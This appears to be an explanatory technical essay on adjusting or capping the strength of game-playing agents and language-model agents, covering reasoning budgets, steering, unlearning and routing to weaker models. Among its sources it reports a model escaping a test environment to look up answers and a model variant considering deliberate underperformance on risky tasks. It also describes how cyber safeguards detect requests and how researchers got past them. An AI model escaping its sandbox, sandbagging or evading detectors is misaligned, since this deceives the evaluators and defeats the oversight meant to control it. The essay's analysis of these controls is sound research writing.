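The simulation and dropout versions come near balance with several opponents, with similar results in Othello. Neither can become weak enough to give the random player a fair game, and they won 94–100% of their matches against it across the three games. Fujita suggests switching to a weaker algorithm when the opponent's past games, or a position that stays bad for it, show that it is far behind.

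The score version balances with the random player but loses to almost every other opponent. The exceptions are on the 6-by-6 Othello board, where it won 27, lost 44 and drew 29 games against the minimax player used for tuning, and won 63, lost 6 and drew 31 against the new one. Fujita explains that the agent damages its own position to avoid winning and then can't repair it before the game ends.

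Fujita concludes that the simulation and dropout versions can adjust to every type of opponent except the random player. This is a generous use of "adjust", since it includes the simulation version's 22 wins and 76 losses against the stronger MCTS player. On the full Othello board, as in Connect4, results can differ greatly between the two sides even when the average looks balanced. The simulation version won 59% of its games there against the new minimax player, but it won 90% when it moved first and 28% when it moved second.

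The comparison with a fixed agent raises a more serious doubt about whether the simulation version really adapted to each opponent. If it had, its scores should vary less from one opponent to the next than a fixed agent's would, but they vary about as much. Against the four weaker programs on the ladder it scored 23%, 46%, 69.5% and 98%, and a fixed agent rated 1500 should score 21%, 49%, 70% and 96%. The other games give the same result. On the full Othello board, for example, the version scored 37.5%, 54.5%, 66% and 96.5% against those four, and a fixed agent rated 1540 should score 39%, 51%, 66% and 97%.

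Only the games against AlphaZero show clear adaptation. The simulation version scored 50% against it in Connect4 and 56% on the full Othello board, while the fixed agents should score 6% and 8%. Every weaker opponent probably soon falls far behind the full-strength agent, which then plays much of the game at a low setting whichever of them it faces. AlphaZero doesn't fall behind, so the agent stays at full strength. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so some adaptation to the weaker opponents could have gone unnoticed. Playing a fixed agent of the same average strength against all eight opponents would settle whether the agent adapts to the weaker ones.

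The value v of a position doesn't measure the opponent's skill. A value of 0.8 may mean that the opponent generally plays badly, or that a good player has made one mistake. At the start of a game, v is near zero whoever the opponent is, so even a beginner faces the agent at full strength in the opening.

### Giving back won games

An agent that weakens itself when it is winning will sometimes lose the game as a result. In a Connect4 game that Fujita describes, the simulation version estimated a high chance of winning and so searched very little. Its opponent needed one disc in the sixth column to complete a line of four, but the agent played in the first column and lost. Searching two plies ahead would have revealed the threat. Fujita points out that the network's value is based on the agent continuing to search properly. Cutting the search because the value is high therefore makes the value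 inaccurate.

The score version's swings are larger. In one Othello game, the opponent's mistake let the agent take a corner, where a disc can never be flipped. The agent instead made a move that gave the opponent a corner, and the average value fell from 0.83 to −0.61. Four turns later it had risen to 0.49.

A game in which the agent adjusts its strength can end with an even score and still be a poor experience. Ikeda and Viennot argue that the weaker player must not notice that the opponent is controlling the game, because winning is no fun if the opponent obviously made mistakes on purpose. They list several things that can make a Go move look unnatural, such as a bad local shape or an odd order of moves. Even a good move can look like a deliberate mistake if it is too advanced for the player to understand.

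Their Go program Nomitan, an MCTS player of about strong amateur level, therefore checks both how much a move gives away and how natural it looks. Naturalness here is the probability that strong human players would choose the move, according to a model trained on game records. After an ordinary search, the program applies these rules (the numbers are examples):

1. If the best move's estimated chance of winning is more than 10 percentage points above the next best, play it.
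2. If the best chance is under 30%, play the best move, so that the program doesn't lose without a fight.
3. If the best chance is between 30% and 45%, play the most natural of the moves within 5 points of the best.
4. If the best chance is above 45%, play the worst move that is still natural enough. A move that gives up 3 to 4 points needs a naturalness of at least 10%, and one that gives up 6 to 8 points needs 40%. If no move qualifies, play the best one.

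Ikeda and Viennot illustrate the rules with five moves:

| Move | Chance of winning | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 15% |
| B | 51% | 25% |
| C | 49% | 15% |
| D | 48% | 25% |
| E | 38% | 30% |

With the upper limit at 45%, the program is too far ahead, so it plays D, which gives up six points but still looks reasonable. C gives up less but isn't natural enough, and E gives up far too much. If the limit were 60%, the game would count as balanced and the program would play B, the most natural of the three best moves.

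These rules could have prevented both of AlphaDDA's blunders, since each blunder gave up far more than any of the limits allows. They also make the agent slower to give back a large lead, so a much weaker player may still lose. This is partly intended, because Ikeda and Viennot want the program to win if the player makes an obvious mistake.

Shi, Fan and colleagues write that the method worked on Nomitan but they had problems applying it to state-of-the-art programs. One possible reason is that a much stronger program evaluates even a small lead as nearly decisive. Its estimated chance of winning can then drop from 90% to 40% after a single natural-looking move, and the rules have few moves with estimates in between to choose from.

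## Turning down a language-model agent

A language-model agent writes out its reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. Several controls used in board games have counterparts here. An operator can shorten the model's reasoning, much as one shortens a game engine's search, or ask the model to act like a beginner, which resembles giving Maia-2 a low rating. But a language model has many separate skills, so an operator may want to lower one of them and leave the rest alone.

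### Limits on reasoning

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning budget limits how many tokens the model may spend before it answers. *Mid-Think* (2026) gives a smooth curve for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on the 500 competition problems of the MATH-500 test:

| Budget setting | Average output in tokens | Correct answers |
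|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reasoning) | 899 | 86.3% |
| 0.1 | 1,563 | 87.4% |
| 0.2 | 1,880 | 89.2% |
| 0.3 | 2,171 | 91.6% |
| 0.4 | 2,473 | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 2,853 | 92.8% |
| 0.6 | 3,245 | 93.6% |
| 1 (no limit) | 4,904 | 94.4% |

Every increase in the budget raises the score, so an operator could use this curve to choose a setting. But the scores span only eight points. The lowest score is 86.3% because the model solves most of these problems without a separate reasoning stage, just as KataGo plays very strong Go without search.

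Other curves aren't smooth at the low end. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) measured a model on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images:

| Token limit | Score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 61.6% |
| 2,000 | 67.7% |
| 4,000 | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 75.2% |
| 16,000 | 76.0% |

The model was weakest with a short reasoning budget and stronger with none. If a difficulty slider set this budget, lowering it from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 would weaken the model, but lowering it from 1,000 to zero would make the model stronger than at 2,000. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) reports the same dip for two models on MATH-500 and attributes it to the abrupt cutoff, which forces the model to guess partway through its reasoning.

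The limit on reasoning has to come from the software that runs the model, because models don't reliably follow a budget in the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to use 256 tokens on school-level word problems, and it used 433. When the prompt allowed 1,024, it used 735. Accuracy was the same at every requested budget. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) enforced the limit by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker when the model reached it, then letting the model answer. It tested limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000. Most models improved sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off, so most of the useful range lies within the first step or two. Some models did worse on some tasks with higher limits.

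The budget a model needs varies even on the same problems. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest one at which the score is at least 95% of the unlimited score and stays there at every larger budget. On MATH-500 this was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. In the first table, the 95% threshold for Qwen3-14B is a score of 89.7%, which the model first reaches at setting 0.3, with an average output of about 2,200 tokens.

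A general formula is therefore not much help. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) proposes that accuracy at budget b follows

A(b) = A_max · (1 − e^(−b/τ))

plus an error term, with τ at about 1,000 tokens. Without the error term, this gives zero accuracy at zero budget and 12% of the maximum at 128 tokens. In the same tests, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 92% with reasoning switched off, and Gemini-2.5-Pro reached its best score, 90%, at 128 tokens.

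A limit can even make an agent stronger. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports higher accuracy on several tasks under a budget, possibly because the limit stops the model from repeating itself endlessly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026, did best at running a simulated vending-machine business on "high" effort rather than "max". Lowering the effort of a very strong model may not make it weak by ordinary standards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that even at medium effort, Fable 5 beat every other leading model on one difficult programming test.

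### Limits on steps and tools

A step limit is easy to enforce but hard to calibrate from published results, because a score at one fixed limit doesn't show how performance changes with the limit. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, on ExploitBench. In this test, an agent tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and can earn up to 16 flags for progress on each. With a limit of 300 turns, the model averaged 10.44 flags. When the software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early without full success, the average rose only to 10.75, so the model evidently gained little from the turns it had left unused. These results don't show how it would perform with a limit of 30 or 100 turns.

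A step limit should also weaken an agent more on long tasks than on short ones. A limit of 50 steps doesn't affect a task that takes 20, but it makes one that takes 80 impossible unless the agent finds a shorter route. Shortening a Go program's search has a similar effect, since the program can still work out short sequences but not long ladders.

Removing the same tool can weaken one agent much more than another. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to note-keeping files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved the performance of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, so removing the files would weaken Fable 5 more. In *Pokémon FireRed*, however, Fable 5 relied less on aids than earlier Claude models did. It finished the game using only images of the screen, while they struggled even with extra aids.

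Limits on an agent's tools also depend on the barrier around the agent. In August 2026, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 escaped a closed test environment and looked online for the test's answers (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

### Asking the model to act like a beginner

Trainee teachers can practise on a simulated student, and real students can learn by explaining a subject to one. Both uses need a model that performs below its own level. The usual method is to describe the student in the prompt, but the model matches that student poorly. According to *HACHIMI-II* (2026), the model's own ability largely determines the simulated student's level, so simulated students who should differ are much alike. They also rarely make the mistakes that real students make. *StudentSim* (2026) also describes the opposite fault, in which the model overacts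 and fails problems that the student would solve.

Comparing average scores isn't enough to measure the match. *PS²* (2026) defines it as the similarity between a model's answers and those of real students at the same level. One simple version adds up the smaller of the two percentages for each possible answer. With invented figures for one algebra question, it works like this:

| Answer | Real students | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
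|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 95% | 40% |
| Sign error | 45% | 2% | 10% |
| Other error | 15% | 3% | 50% |
| Overlap with real students | – | 45% | 65% |

Simulation 1 is far too strong. Simulation 2 has exactly the right score, but a teacher practising on it would rarely see the sign error that real students make most often.

A useful simulated student also needs an uneven set of skills. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) sets the goal of suppressing chosen skills while preserving others, so that the student can, for example, add fractions but not divide them. A single word such as "novice" doesn't specify which skills to suppress.

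*HACHIMI-II* asks the model to predict what a particular student will do next, rather than telling it to be a weak student. The model can then use its knowledge of the correct solution to work out where the student will go wrong. Maia-2 also predicts other people's choices, but it was trained on human games, and a prompt can't replace that training. Either kind of prompt, like Maia-2's rating input, can't cap the model's strength if the user can change it.

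### Scaling an internal adjustment

A developer can also add a correction to the model's internal numbers while it runs, and multiply that correction by an adjustable factor. Li and Chen (2026), in *Learning to Decide, Not to Reason*, trained corrections of this kind without changing the original weights. At eight points in the network, the internal numbers h become

h′ = h + α · g · u

Here u is the learned correction, g is a value between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current input, and α is the strength setting. At α = 0 the model gives exactly its original answers. These are the scores of Qwen3.5-4B at both ends of the range:

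| Task | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (research-level mathematics, multiple choice) | 22.4% | 79.6% |
| SearchQA (finding answers in search results) | 68.1% | 80.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 90.6% | 89.8% |

On LiveMath, the setting can change the score by 57 points, from about the level of guessing to a high score. On the last two tasks it has almost no effect, because the original model already scores about as high as the correction can bring it. Li and Chen found that scores generally rose steadily with α, although LiveMath peaked at 0.75. That peak was 1.2 points above the score at full strength, or one or two questions out of 124, so it may be due to chance.

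This control removes an added skill and can't take the model below its original level unless α is negative. Li and Chen advise against negative α for any correction that switches the model from long reasoning to direct answers. Accuracy then collapses below the original level, and making the negative value smaller doesn't restore it.

Anthropic briefly planned to cap a model's ability with internal adjustments. The first system card for Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), described safeguards that would make the model less effective at developing advanced language models. The methods included altered prompts, steering vectors (corrections to the model's internal numbers, like Li and Chen's) and small additions to the weights. Users would not see when the safeguards applied, which Anthropic estimated would be in about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic replaced the safeguards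 within days with a visible switch to another model.

The objection to a hidden control is partly practical. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was hard or the control was on, and researchers who test the model may unknowingly measure the weakened version.

### Removing selected knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to simulated students, because a model that is only prompted to act as a student tends to drift back towards expert answers. If the simulated student stays too competent, the person teaching it may stop explaining and accept its answers. The teaching is supposed to bring the knowledge back, whereas its return would be a failure if unlearning were used to cap an agent's strength.

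The evidence is mixed on whether further training brings back unlearned knowledge. Researchers have often recovered much of it with a short period of training, sometimes on related material that didn't contain the missing facts. This suggests that unlearning can block the use of knowledge without erasing it, much as Maia-2 at a low rating still represents threats that it fails to act on. Some newer methods make recovery take more time and compute, but they don't prevent it. Models that never saw the material also tend to take longer to learn it than models that unlearned it take to recover it.

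Testing whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model requires a comparison model that never had it. Suppose a model scores 80% on a subject, 30% after unlearning and 65% after further training. If the comparison model also goes from 30% to 65% with the same training, the training taught the subject from scratch. If it reaches only 40%, most of the first model's gain came from knowledge that was still there.

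Li and Chen's results are another reason not to treat a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability. Their correction for LiveMath took 12 minutes to train on 35 example answers. That is far too little training to teach a model research-level mathematics, so the original weights probably already contained most of what it needed.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. This isn't a control that someone can adjust after training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that this extra training steadily improved the model's hacking, so it cut security-related data at two stages but kept general programming tasks.

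Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Their effect was probably limited because exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Still, the reduction is part of the weights, so it also applies to downloaded copies.

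### Sending some requests to a weaker model

Fable 5 has a cap that applies only to certain subjects. When its safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, copying the model's abilities into a competitor, or developing advanced AI, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The safeguards detect cyberattacks in two stages. A small detector checks the model's internal numbers on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they turn on automatic switching.

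Wherever this works, Opus 4.8 sets the level of the cap. Anthropic tested both models on cyberattack tasks, with the safeguards off for Mythos 5:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploit for a Firefox flaw | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Share of ExploitBench flags | 78% | 40% |
| Finding a flaw and gaining some control over memory (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |

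The same switch lowers the agent's score by 80 percentage points on the first test and by fewer than six on the last, so no single number describes how much weaker it makes the agent. It barely limits the agent's ability to reproduce known flaws.

Anthropic didn't publish Fable 5's scores on these tests. It inferred that they would nearly equal Opus 4.8's, because the safeguards triggered consistently. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Fable 5, the stronger model, therefore did some work before the switch to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says the safeguards kept it from making any progress on the tested attack tasks.

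The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, so Fable 5 would score almost the same as Mythos 5 on a general benchmark. Only tests on the restricted subjects can reveal the cap or a gap in it.

Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to both models because researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the safeguards. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. If so, the researchers got past the detector but gained nothing beyond the cap. Judging a breach by what it gains beyond the cap is sensible, though the standard comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

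Anthropic then trained a detector that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. This is the usual drawback of a cap by subject, because finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and concedes that it probably can't make any model completely resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 confirms that the company nevertheless kept the arrangement for the next version.

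### What replaces the ladder

Language-model agents usually work on tasks instead of playing opponents, so testers need another fixed scale. The simplest is the same set of tasks at every setting. Awarding partial credit, as ExploitBench does with its flags, shows a decline earlier than counting only complete successes.

A task set is useless for measuring an agent's strength once the agent solves nearly every task, just as games against a random player are a poor measure of a strong program. Anthropic has stopped using Cybench, an older hacking test, for this reason. Scores are also less informative if the agent can look up the answers. A test understates an agent's strength if the model deliberately holds back. Anthropic saw one variant of Mythos 5 consider doing this on a small fraction of risky biology tasks.

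Human working time gives tasks a common scale. Testers record how long each task takes a skilled person, and then fit the agent's chance of success on a task of length t with a curve such as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability p of completing a task of length t follows the Elo formula, with 400 · b · log₁₀(h/t) as the rating difference, so each task acts as an opponent whose strength depends on its length. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, an eight-hour task gives p = 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

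The times need to be measured, because estimates vary widely. In one Anthropic exercise, pairs of people using Mythos 5 spent 16 hours designing ways to protect crops from a disease. Experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Games against rated programs restore a real scale of strength, but only for one skill. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against a set of eight chess engines. Gemini-3.1-Pro was rated 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol 2071. Even if every game had been evenly matched, 32 games without draws would leave a margin of error of about ±120 points on each rating, so it is uncertain which of these two models is stronger.

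The bottom of the scale is even less reliable. A small chess model called C1-4B lost all 32 games and received a rating of 514. Two unfinished versions of Bhaskar and colleagues' own model received the same rating, which suggests that the method gives 514 to any player that never scores. Their finished model, with only about 4 billion weights, was rated 2697. It is far stronger at chess than GPT-5.6-Sol, but that doesn't make it a stronger agent at other tasks.

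### How many attempts a cap allows

A cap on an agent's success rate has to state the number of attempts. If an agent succeeds on 20% of independent tries, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 1 − 0.328 ≈ 67%

This helps a user only if they can tell which answer is right. Someone with five contradictory legal opinions and no way to check them has about a 20% chance of picking the right one. But if the task is to write a program that breaks into a test computer, the user can check each attempt by running it.

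Repeated tries also lengthen the time horizon. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, the agent in the example has an even chance of completing a task of about 13 hours if it gets five independent tries and can check the results. A cap that a developer describes as "two hours" would then allow much longer tasks.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. Li and Chen's original model answered 23.4% of the LiveMath questions correctly when it always chose its most likely output. If each of eight random tries had an independent 23.4% chance of being right on every question, at least one try would have been right on 88% of the questions. The actual figure was 57.3%. If an agent always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never the others, more tries don't help.

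Scores based on different numbers of attempts can't be compared directly. Maier reports that Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts, whereas the CyberGym scores above are based on one. If the three attempts were independent, the released Kimi model, which scored 81%, could have an average success rate per attempt as low as 43%. If it solved the same tasks on every attempt, that rate would also be 81%.

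To find the success rate per try that keeps the chance of success in k independent tries below a limit L, a developer can use

p = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/k)

If the limit is a 20% chance of success over five tries, a test that allows one try per task would have to show a success rate below about 4.4%.

Reducing the reasoning budget can make this problem worse because the user can fit more tries into the same number of tokens. In the first table of this section, Qwen3-14B used 899 tokens per problem without reasoning and 4,904 with no limit on reasoning, so five short tries use fewer tokens than one long one. If the user can check the answers, the extra tries may recover some or all of the lost strength. To cap strength, an operator therefore has to limit the total work on a task as well as the work in each try.

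A company that runs a model on its own servers can count attempts and look for patterns in them. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests. Moonshot can't do this for downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose users are limited only by their time and computing power in how many attempts they can make.
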